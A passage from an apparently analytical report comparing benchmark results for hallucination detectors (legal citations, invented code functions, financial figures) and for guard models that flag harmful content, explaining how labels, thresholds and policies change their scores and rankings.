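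Another experiment by Chundru and Biswas helps explain the poor transfer. When they removed the source text from HaluEval's question-answering items, the detector's F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. It recognised ChatGPT's false answers almost as well without the source, so its high score was little evidence that it could compare a claim with a research abstract. On summaries, removing the source lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73.

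### One legal citation through two checks

Lawyers have filed court documents that cite cases a language model invented, and others that cite real cases for claims those cases don't support. Software can detect an invented case by looking it up, but detecting an unsupported claim requires reading the court's opinion.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a defamation suit, *Jakes v. Youngblood*. A brief filed in 2025 cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007). According to the brief, the court there had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement.

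An existence check splits the citation into its parts. Here, the case should begin on page 1123 of volume 916 of A.2d, a published series of court decisions. The software looks up that location and checks whether the name, court and year it finds match those in the brief. This citation passes because the case is real.

To check whether the opinion supports the brief's claim, a detector needs the opinion's text. It has to find what the court wrote about defamation claims, especially on pages 1128 and 1129, and decide whether any of it amounts to the rule in the brief. The opinion doesn't discuss identifying the defamatory words in a complaint, so the brief's claim fails the check. A filter that only looked up citations would have let the claim through.

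A lookup does catch some subtler errors, such as a real database number attached to the wrong case name. In another suit, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number for *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

No database records whether a case supports a particular sentence. A court may state a rule in different words, reject it, or mention it only as one party's argument. To establish that nothing in an opinion supports a claim, a detector has to check the whole opinion. Checking a quotation is much easier, because software can search for the exact words.

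### How well detectors check legal citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson assembled 1,300 short texts and tested detectors on 390 of them. One thousand of the 1,300 texts came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 contained language models' descriptions of court decisions, and the researchers checked those descriptions by hand. Detectors had to pick out the incorrect passages, and most could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

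| Error | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misdescribed decision | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent citations may overstate how well detectors would catch citations invented by a model. The researchers made up names of law report series, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a detector could recognise some of these citations without looking anything up. A model might instead cite a real series and a plausible volume.

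Recall was lowest for page numbers, even though checking them is mechanical in principle. Many free copies of court opinions lack the official page numbers, which are often available only from the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis. About 20% of the opinions the detectors retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Gaps in the free CourtListener database also cause false alarms. The test contains 132 correct citations that a lookup there doesn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better detectors also searched other sources. GPT-5, for example, correctly accepted one of these citations after finding a federal court document that cited the same case.

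Across all errors, GPT-5 had a recall of 0.84 but a precision of only 0.41, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Its F1 was 0.55. Claude Code had a recall of 0.63, a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.69. Without search, GPT-5's recall fell to 0.58. But search was slow, and GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 30% of the texts, sometimes before it had checked every citation.

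The 300 descriptions of court decisions also show the weakness of consistency checks. The original labels came from asking a model the same question twice and treating matching answers as correct, which gave 115 correct descriptions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson checked all 300 in Westlaw and found only 42 correct, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong.

### When the detector already has the opinion

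Support checks are more accurate when the detector doesn't have to find the source. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven models the full text of New York appeal decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. A language model wrote a quarter of the claims to be supported by the decision, half to contradict it and a quarter to have no basis in it.

Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5% of the bad claims and rejected almost none of the good ones. As a filter, it would have a recall of about 0.97 and an F1 of about 0.98. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 19% of the bad claims. The test may favour Gemini, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to collect the real examples they modelled the claims on.

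All seven models were worse at detecting unsupported claims than contradictions. On average, they accepted 15.4% of claims with no basis in the decision and 4.3% of claims that contradicted it. Llama accepted 49% and 4%. The unsupported claims that were hardest to detect mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cites. Among the contradictions, models did worst on claims that took their words from the opinion but attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

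Whether some of these errors count as mistakes depends on how strictly one defines support. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites the law the defendant broke, section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, but doesn't describe the offence, so Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported. Models often accepted it, and many lawyers probably would too, since the citation identifies the offence.

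### Functions that don't exist

Language models invent functions in code, much as they invent cases in legal writing. A model might write `df.remove_nulls()`, which looks like a command from the data library pandas but doesn't exist. Running the program exposes the error, so researchers can label such code without relying on human judgment.

In *Delulu*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) used this method to build 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven programming languages. Each pair has a correct completion and one that differs only in an invented function, parameter, variable or import (a line that loads a library). They kept a pair only if the correct version ran and the other produced the expected error. Eight language models then judged the completions without running them. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, classified both completions correctly in 92.1% of all pairs, but in only 83.4%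 of those where the error was in an import. The weakest model scored 52.3% overall, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

As in MedHallu, how the hard examples were chosen affects the ranking. Erfanian and colleagues chose examples that had fooled a panel of three OpenAI models and one other model. No Anthropic model was on the panel, so the test probably makes OpenAI's judges look worse compared with Claude.

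Developers also use static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Python code from six language models. The table compares one tool, Pyright, with OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, on programs that GPT-4 wrote for three sets of problems. The results cover errors of every kind, and F1 is calculated from the published precision and recall.

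| Problems | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Pyright | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| DS-1000 | o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Odex | Pyright | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Odex | o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| BigCodeBench | Pyright | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| BigCodeBench | o3-mini | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The static tools caught between 14% and 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the problems. After studying the missed cases by hand, Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimate that no static method could catch more than 48.5% to 77% of errors, presumably counting errors of all kinds, since the tools caught up to 85% of invented library features. A Python variable's contents may be known only when the program runs, so a tool that doesn't run it can't always tell whether a function exists.

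Running the code is a stronger check, but a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. Erfanian and colleagues left such mistakes out of their test because labelling them would require project-specific tests or human judgment. Similarly, checking whether a court opinion supports a legal claim requires someone to interpret the opinion.

### Figures and terms in finance

Financial answers mix facts that software can compare, such as a reported profit, with statements that need interpretation. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 808 chatbot conversations based on Korean financial documents. A language model had inserted errors into the final replies of half the conversations, and human annotators had reviewed these errors. The false positive rates below are derived from the models' precision and recall on this balanced test.

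| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Larger Qwen models missed fewer wrong numbers but were hardly better at detecting misused financial terms. Wrong numbers may also be a small part of the problem in practice. Cho and colleagues examined 224 hallucinations from a working financial chatbot and found 22 number errors and 73 invented details.

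The commercial models also often treated refusals as faults, even though a chatbot should say when the documents don't contain the answer. A filter that did this would block honest replies. Cho and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether the documents could answer the question before judging the reply. It was 90% accurate at telling good answers, hallucinations and refusals apart, compared with 86% for GPT-5. Its training examples came from the same automated process as the test examples, but were based on different institutions' documents.

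How easily number errors are caught depends on the test and the detector. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found that a language model missed only 6.8% of number errors in answers about US company filings. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of those that involved the size of a figure, judged against human labels on 50 samples. A detector can compare a copied figure with the source, but it has to recalculate a growth rate or a total. *FinGround* (2026) describes a detector that reconstructs the formula behind a calculated figure. The detector's F1 score was 0.91 overall and 0.88 on numerical claims, its weakest category.

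PHANTOM is a test that Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built from long financial filings. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that a detector could do well on its original answers without reading the filings. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of at least 0.80.

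They therefore generated new errors of nine types. The detector missed 5.3% of the errors about regulations, 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the errors written in PHANTOM's original style. It was more likely to miss answers that differed greatly from the correct one than answers with a small change. Its overall accuracy was 80%, but flagging every answer would have scored 89%, because 89% of the answers in the set were hallucinations. A revised detector reached 96%, but its instructions included the correct answer, which a filter in a real product wouldn't have.

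## How much harmful content guard models catch

Guard models judge text against a policy, and policies differ, whereas a detector checking an answer about company finances can compare it with the company's filing. In a 2026 comparison of 14 guard models, the share of harmful texts they caught ranged from 16% to 84%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked second to last in that comparison, but in another 2026 test it had the best score of any model except the testers' own.

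### From policy to verdict

A guard model is usually a language model with extra training in labelling text. *Shieldstral* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral, describes a simple design. The model receives an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to check. It doesn't write a reply. The software looks only at the raw scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

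$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With raw scores of 1.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", $s$ is 0.69. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so it would flag the text. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.8 would let the text through.

Guard models differ in whether and when they explain their verdicts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that takes no policy as input and writes no text. It produces 14 scores at once, one for each kind of harm, and flags the text if any score reaches 0.5. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first, which lets a developer see how it applied the policy but takes longer. The guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict in a single token and explains it only on request.

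Iris Content Guard learned its 14 categories from about 167,000 training examples, so it would need retraining to cover another. Models that read their policy at run time, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can apply a new policy without retraining. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that writes its own policy to find posts about cheating. But OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

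Some guard models have a built-in list of harms but can also follow a different policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 comes with its own list, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes replacing it with the rules of the social network Bluesky. In the same study, Shieldstral needed ten separate questions about each post, one per type of harm, so a long policy can multiply the number of queries needed to check a post.

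To teach Shieldstral to judge only the harm named in the question, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each contained one kind of harm but not a closely related one. Mistral then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" to a question about the harm in the text and "no" to a question about the related harm. On a test with a separately designed set of categories, Shieldstral's F1 was 0.91. For example, the correct answer in this test is "no" when the text describes a kidnapping and the question is about physical injury.

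### OpenAI's two stages

When OpenAI follows its fast classifier with a slower reasoning model, the system flags a harmful text only if both models flag it, so its recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the reasoning model's recall on the texts it receives. False positive rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts are harmful. The classifier has a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.20, and the reasoning model has 0.85 and 0.05.

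| Arrangement | Harmful texts flagged | Acceptable texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 196 | 1,960 | 9% |
| Reasoning model alone | 170 | 490 | 26% |
| Classifier, then reasoning model | 167 | 98 | 63% |

The combination misses three more harmful texts than the reasoning model alone, but the reasoning model processes only 22% of the traffic. Real results would probably be worse, because the acceptable texts that the classifier sends to the reasoning model are likely to look harmful, and the reasoning model would wrongly flag more than 5% of them. Even with this arrangement, the checks take a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

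### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 texts

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 openly available models on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. By the researchers' labels, 54.7% of the texts were harmful. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
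|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B (Alibaba) | 84.0% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 77.3% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 68.8% | 25% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 24% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 24% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 36% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
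| PoliteGuard (Intel) | 58.7% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 22% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 45.5% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 33.3% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 24.9% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harmful text worse than a false alarm. But recall alone can be misleading. PoliteGuard, a classifier for impolite messages, ranks above Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard even though it was close to flagging at random, catching 59% of the harmful texts but also flagging 54% of the acceptable ones. Only six of the 14 models have a higher F1 score than a filter that flags everything, and the best scores 0.05 higher.

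Recall also varied with the kind of harm.

| Category | Average of 14 models | Qwen3Guard | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 42% | 82% | 61% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 19% | 81% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 48% | 33% | 34% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 78% | 30% | 27% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 22% | 57% | 22% |
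| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 90% | 19% | 23% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 92% | 12% | 9% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 44% | 21% | 11% |

No model was best in every category. MD-Judge caught 99% of the texts about violence and about suicide. EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier, was best on harassment and profanity but among the worst on violence. The figures for suicide and self-harm are the least certain because that category has only 173 texts.

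In Harsh and colleagues' data, the correlation between model size and recall is 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 models. They conclude that larger models are no safer, and they describe the relationship as inverse even though the correlation is positive. The models also differ in policy and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### What the benchmark counted as harmful

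About 85% of the benchmark's texts, including all of the acceptable ones and 73% of the harmful ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings taken from web pages. Its labels come from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if any of seven scores, including one for profanity, was above 0.5. Most of the benchmark therefore measures how often a guard model and another classifier agree on whether web text is rude.

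The guard models were also given only part of the text that the labels describe. Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts, but each toxicity score is the average of the prompt's score and the score of the text that followed it. If a harmless prompt scores 0.10 and a vicious continuation scores 0.95, the average is 0.525 and the prompt counts as harmful. A guard model that correctly passes the prompt is then counted as having missed harmful content. BeaverTails, the other large source, has a similar problem because its human labels apply to a question and answer together.

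Two of the datasets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist of the dangerous requests that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI safety. Together they make up 0.6% of the harmful texts. Recall on each dataset was:

| Guard model | HarmBench (103 texts) | StrongREJECT (154) | BeaverTails (11,553) | RealToxicityPrompts (31,583 harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 100% | 55% | 95% | 80% |
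| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 93% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81% | 83% | 36% | 20% |

Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard caught most of the dangerous requests, but Qwen3Guard missed almost half of those in StrongREJECT. The paper's warning that widely used models miss up to 75% of harmful content is based mainly on results from RealToxicityPrompts.

Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of the texts that Harsh and colleagues label explicit harm and 83% of those they label implicit harm. A difference in policy explains this gap better than their suggestion that the model relies on keywords. The implicit group appears to consist of harassment, profanity and threats, and swear words are the easiest thing for a keyword filter to find. Llama Guard 4's list of hazards doesn't include swearing or ordinary insults, so it should let many of these texts through.

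The toxicity cut-off of 0.5 also matters because changing it changes which verdicts count as correct, even though every model's verdicts stay the same.

| Toxicity cut-off | Share of texts that count as harmful | Qwen3Guard recall | Best F1 of any model | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 71% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 79% | 76% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 84% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
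| 0.6 | 32% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.39 |

At the two lowest cut-offs, every guard model did worse than a filter that flags everything. F1 peaks at 0.4 for the five models with the highest recall, although Harsh and colleagues defend a cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there. F1 also tends to rise with the share of texts that are harmful, so a peak in F1 doesn't show that a cut-off is right. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off, but DynaGuard had the highest F1 at 0.6 and Granite Guardian had the highest at 0.7.

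### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted texts it labeled "controversial", one of its three labels, as harmful. Counting them as safe would have cut its recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and dropped it to tenth place. Its precision would have risen from 0.69 to 0.89, and its false positive rate would have fallen from 46% to about 7%.

When both models flag about 7% of acceptable texts, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the harmful ones and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. This suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard's recall is low partly because it was worse at telling harmful texts from acceptable ones on these labels, and not only because it is cautious about flagging texts.

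Whether it is better to count "controversial" prompts as harmful depends on the test. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for the larger, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Counting these prompts as harmful raises its F1 from 0.76 to 0.91 on the Aegis dataset but lowers it from 0.83 to 0.69 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which only about 7% are toxic.

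### The policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard has no policy of its own, so whoever tests it has to write one. Harsh and colleagues used a separate policy for each of their eight categories. They took the broad heading of "safety" from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency, but defined the categories themselves, and they don't print the policies. If the policy on threats covered only threats, the model would have been right to pass an insult filed in that category.

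*TWGuard* (2026) reports using Llama Guard's template. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* prints the broad policy its testers wrote, which lists nine kinds of harm and exempts news, fiction and education. Profanity isn't on the list, so a curse with no threat or harassment would count as safe under this policy but harmful in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark.

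Different policies may help explain why the same model gets different scores on the same data. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.80 for the smaller model on ToxicChat, using a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's own policies. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports 0.71.

The comparison by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, also covers models from NVIDIA, Meta, Alibaba, Google and IBM. The firm made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the models, but says it did the analysis independently. Like Harsh and colleagues, it scored only prompts, using 7,232 from three datasets. It averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so one prompt from XSTest, the smallest dataset, counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words. Artificial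 Analysis concludes that no guard model is best overall, because some catch more harmful prompts and others block fewer safe ones.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The 120-billion-parameter version was correct on 46.3% of texts and the 20-billion-parameter version on 43.6%. The general-purpose model that the larger version was built from scored 32.5%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. A model can score below 50% on this measure even if most of its individual verdicts are right. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but with five of them and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five 47% of the time.

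gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, relative to other guard models, when it had the exact rule at issue. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, took rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI and generated test items for each rule in 13 language settings. The harmful responses break a rule without sounding malicious, and the acceptable ones engage with the same kind of request before steering it somewhere safe.

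| Guard model | Recall on responses | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B (Zhao and colleagues' own) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Zhao and colleagues gave the rule only to the two leading models. The others had to judge by their own categories, which may not cover a duty that appears only in, say, Korean regulation. Having the rule probably explains much of the gap. Even with the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than half of the harmful responses. On six older multilingual tests, it averaged 0.71, behind PolyGuard-Qwen at 0.77 and barely ahead of Qwen3Guard at 0.69.

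### Full-text scores on responses

An output filter has to judge the response, not the prompt, because a harmful prompt can get a harmless response, such as a refusal. A guard model that reacts to the prompt will flag the harmless responses too. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one harmful and one safe. An early version of their guard model flagged the harmful response and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of the pairs.

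The table below gives F1 for guard models that read the whole response. Most of the figures come from Kavumba and colleagues' collection of published results, and those for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral from a similar table by Lenin and colleagues. The last row is calculated from the share of harmful responses that Lenin and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
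|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as harmful | 0.872 | 0.705 | 0.866 | 0.921 | 0.861 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as safe | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.855 | 0.937 | 0.864 | 0.773 |
| Shieldstral | 0.870 | 0.620 | 0.850 | 0.935 | 0.872 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.863 | 0.642 | 0.844 | 0.947 | 0.832 | 0.754 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.882 | 0.638 | 0.838 | 0.938 | 0.752 | 0.807 |
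| Llama Guard 4 | 0.833 | 0.425 | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.629 | 0.526 | 0.676 | 0.830 | 0.749 | 0.524 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.298 | 0.653 | 0.286 |

gpt-oss-safeguard, near the bottom in Harsh and colleagues' ranking, has the highest score here on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. Its average over the six datasets is 0.81, close to Qwen3Guard's 0.84.

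Llama Guard 4's F1 score ranges from 0.425 on SafeRLHF to 0.889 on XSTest. The SafeRLHF score implies a recall of 27% if the model raised no false alarms, and 35% if its flags were only as accurate as random ones. Either way, it missed about two-thirds of the harmful responses, close to its result in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark.

Every model in the table scored lower on SafeRLHF than a filter that flags every response would, if their testers used the same mix of responses as Lenin and colleagues. Only HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming filter, scored higher than such a filter would, with 0.817. But its developers built some of its training data around an earlier version's errors on these six datasets and used the same datasets to choose its thresholds, so it may not keep its lead on other text.

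### What higher recall costs

Qwen3Guard's two settings in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark show how many more harmless texts a guard model can flag when it is set to catch more harmful ones. Suppose a product handles 10,000 texts, 200 of them harmful, and the guard model has the same error rates as in the benchmark.

| "Controversial" counted as | Harmful texts blocked | Acceptable texts blocked |
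|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94 | about 680 |
| Harmful | 168 | about 4,500 |

The stricter setting stops 74 more harmful texts but blocks about 3,800 more acceptable ones, roughly 50 for each additional harmful text it stops. Ordinary chatbot traffic contains less borderline abuse than RealToxicityPrompts, so the stricter setting would probably block fewer acceptable texts there.

False positive rates on responses vary widely between benchmarks, even for a single model. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged none of the acceptable responses in HarmBench, 4.9% in WildGuardTest, 18.3% in BeaverTails and 27.0% in Aegis 2.0, and caught 93%, 70%, 81% and 92% of the harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce false alarms by relabelling 19,033 borderline training responses as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the model began to classify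 whole subjects as safe. They then made sure that every prompt with a safe training response also had a harmful one.

A guard model that seems lenient in one test can seem strict in another, so operators can't assume it will make the same kind of error on a new kind of traffic. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. All four guard models in that test raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 32.9%. But in *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models on text to and from reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe text.

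Guard models also differ when they score the same items. In a comparison in *Exstill* (2026), the developers' own 4-billion-parameter guard model flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The developers' model caught harmful text about as well as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with F1 scores within one point of each other.

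To make recall easier to compare, Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items, then measured how much harm it still caught. On requests, Iris Content Guard had the highest recall at 78.6%, followed by Qwen3.8-27B at 66.1%. On responses, Iris Content Guard again came first with 93.2%, followed by Shieldstral with 65.7%. The comparison favours their model, Iris Content Guard, because it used Reflection's own test and the policy that the model learned in training.

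The 5% limit changed the ranking. At its usual setting, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on requests as Iris Content Guard (0.885 and 0.888), but under the limit it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models give nearly all their verdicts a probability close to 0 or 1. Correct and false flags therefore get similar scores, and raising the threshold removes both.

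Even a 5% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags when harmful responses are rare. If 2% of 10,000 responses were harmful, Iris Content Guard would flag 186 of the 200 harmful responses and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, so about 28% of its flags would be correct. That may be tolerable for its developers' intended use, which is choosing logged conversations for people to read. A filter that blocked every flagged response would withhold about one in 20 acceptable responses.

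Long policies make a low false positive rate harder to reach. Suppose a model flags a text when any of 14 scores is too high. If each score raised a false alarm on 0.5% of acceptable texts, independently of the others, the model would flag 6.8% of them. Ovalle and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on a labelled sample of the operator's own conversations, and their model allows a separate threshold for each category. An operator could then accept more false alarms on a subject such as chemical weapons, where Iris Content Guard caught only 61.1% of harmful requests under the 5% limit and the best other model caught 65.6%.

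## Why detector scores are hard to compare

gpt-oss-safeguard came near the bottom of one comparison of guard models and near the top of another. Scores for hallucination detectors are no easier to compare. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together, and they write the score of detector $d$ on benchmark $B$ as

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_B\big(\Pi(d(x,y,E)),\ \ell\big)\right]$$

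Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $E$ is any evidence for checking it. $\Pi$ turns the detector's output into the kind of verdict the benchmark scores, for example by applying a threshold. The metric $\mu_B$ compares this verdict with the label $\ell$, and the score is its average over the benchmark's examples.

Only $d$ is entirely a property of the detector. The benchmark's builders choose the examples, labels and metric, and whoever runs the test often chooses $\Pi$. For example, Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful, and the model ranked first instead of tenth as a result. Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks by the unit of text they score, the kinds of error they label and where the errors come from.

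### Spans, claims and whole answers

A benchmark can require a detector to judge whether a whole answer is bad, identify which of its claims are false, or locate the stretch of text (a "span") that contains the error. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity (such as a name) or sentence.

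Suppose the bank's chatbot writes "The account is free". An annotator marks "free" as the error and a detector marks "is free", or the other way round.

| Scoring rule | Detector marks "is free", annotator "free" | Detector marks "free", annotator "is free" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character overlap (shared / all marked characters) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
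| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right sentence | 1 | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1, which accepts a detector's mark if it lies entirely inside an annotator's. They compared it with older metrics on 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a test in which about 11 people marked the errors in each answer. They treated one person's marks as the prediction and built a narrow and a broad reference from everyone else's. The narrow reference contained the characters that most of the others had marked, and the broad one contained every character that any of them had marked.

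| Metric | Narrow reference | Broad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Scoring the same marks against the broad reference cuts exact span F1 by three-quarters and nearly doubles Span Coverage F1. People made these marks, so the scores also give a human baseline. A detector with an exact span F1 of 0.29 would match the majority about as well as a typical annotator does.

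A detector that marks a single character inside each error gets a perfect Span Coverage F1 of 1.000 while covering only 3.1% of the erroneous text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap.

Claim-level scores depend on how the software splits an answer into claims. Suppose a chatbot writes "The Basic account is free and comes with a debit card", and only "free" is wrong. If the software extracts two claims, half are false, but if it also extracts "The bank offers a Basic account", a third are false. A claim-level score therefore reflects both how well the software splits answers and how well it checks the claims.

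Error rates change again when flags on individual claims are used to judge whole answers. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of each other, a filter that blocks any answer with a flagged claim will block about a third of correct answers that contain 20 claims.

### What counts as an error

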